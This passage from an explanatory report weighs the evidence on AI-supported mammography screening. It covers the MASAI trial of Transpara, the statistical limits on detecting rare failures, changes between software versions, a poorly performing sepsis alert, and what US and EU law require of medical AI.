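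In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a commercial neural network called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

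According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. The AI-supported method should therefore need about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a saving of 45%, which is close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The table combines the trial report with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

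| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AusDoc and ecancer both present the 12% as a reduction caused by AI, but the interval is also consistent with no reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the difference nonsignificant.

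The increase in cancers found at screening is much firmer evidence of a difference. But finding cancers is a proxy for preventing illness and death. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Some of the others would probably have appeared after the two years. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need.

The expert panel thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, but two years is too short to know how these cancers would have progressed without treatment. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

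MASAI still strongly supports using this system in this way, and nobody had to read the network's weights to get that evidence. The results apply to radiologists working with the software, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. England began a larger trial in November 2026, which should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

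### Beyond the tested cases

Even a perfect test result leaves room for rare failures. The 3/n limit on a Go program's loss rate after n straight wins applies here too, and statisticians call it the rule of three. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the limit:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. In a programme the size of Norway's, which screens about 250,000 women a year, that rate would mean 250 failures a year. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the system would need 30,000 cases without a failure.

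The limit is much weaker for small groups. If only 30 of the 3,000 patients have a particular condition, seeing no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The limit also holds only for cases like those tested, as KataGo and the X-ray classifiers showed. MASAI used one type of mammography machine, in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists, and did not record race or ethnicity.

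The software may also change. The trial used Transpara 1.7.0, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Version 2.1 had been available to clinics for over a year when the final results appeared. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on 117,709 old examinations from Norway.

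The new version was better overall. It gave the top score of 10 to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old version. However, while 58 cancers moved up to a score of 10, 11 moved down from it. Under MASAI's rules, each of those 11 would have gone to one radiologist instead of two. At least three of them had looked suspicious to both of the original radiologists.

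Among 200 interval cancers, the number with a top score fell only from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers gained a top score and 24 lost one. The total can therefore stay almost the same while the system changes its assessment of nearly a quarter of the patients. Larsen and colleagues used old records, so they could not show whether radiologists would have missed any of these cancers.

A sepsis alert from Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with record-keeping software, shows the risk of adopting a system before outsiders have tested it properly. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the alert on patient records from the University of Michigan's hospital. Its AUC was only 0.63, and it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, despite raising an alert for 18% of hospital stays.

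Sánchez observes that people had not detected this poor performance in routine use. A doctor may notice one absurd alert, but only a systematic comparison with patients' outcomes shows that the alerts are unreliable overall. Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it. That should help it suit local patients, but it also makes one hospital's results a weaker guide to how well the alert works at another.

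### What American and European law requires

Neither the United States nor the European Union generally requires a medical AI system to be interpretable. Both require manufacturers to show that a medical device is suitable for its stated purpose, though the amount of evidence required varies. In the United States, many manufacturers do this by showing that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which may not require a new clinical trial. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and a plan for monitoring the device after it goes on sale.

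American law gives developers one reason to explain their software. It exempts some programs that advise clinicians from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption excludes programs that analyse medical images, so it would not cover Transpara.

The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. It also requires human oversight and continued monitoring. However, the Act as passed in 2024 does not apply these duties to medical devices until August 2027. Europe's data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but a system that only advises a doctor may fall outside that restriction. Rudin writes that it is unclear whether an explanation under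 that law must be faithful to the model.

Both legal systems allow for updates. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for specified future changes, and then make them without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Such plans let manufacturers fix problems quickly, but their value depends on the tests required before each release. Transpara 2.1 would have passed a check of its overall AUC, which would not have revealed that 11 cancers had lost their top score.

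American manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused. Reporting works best when the harm is sudden and obvious. If software gives a mammogram a low score and the woman learns two years later that she has cancer, someone has to check the old image and score to make the connection.
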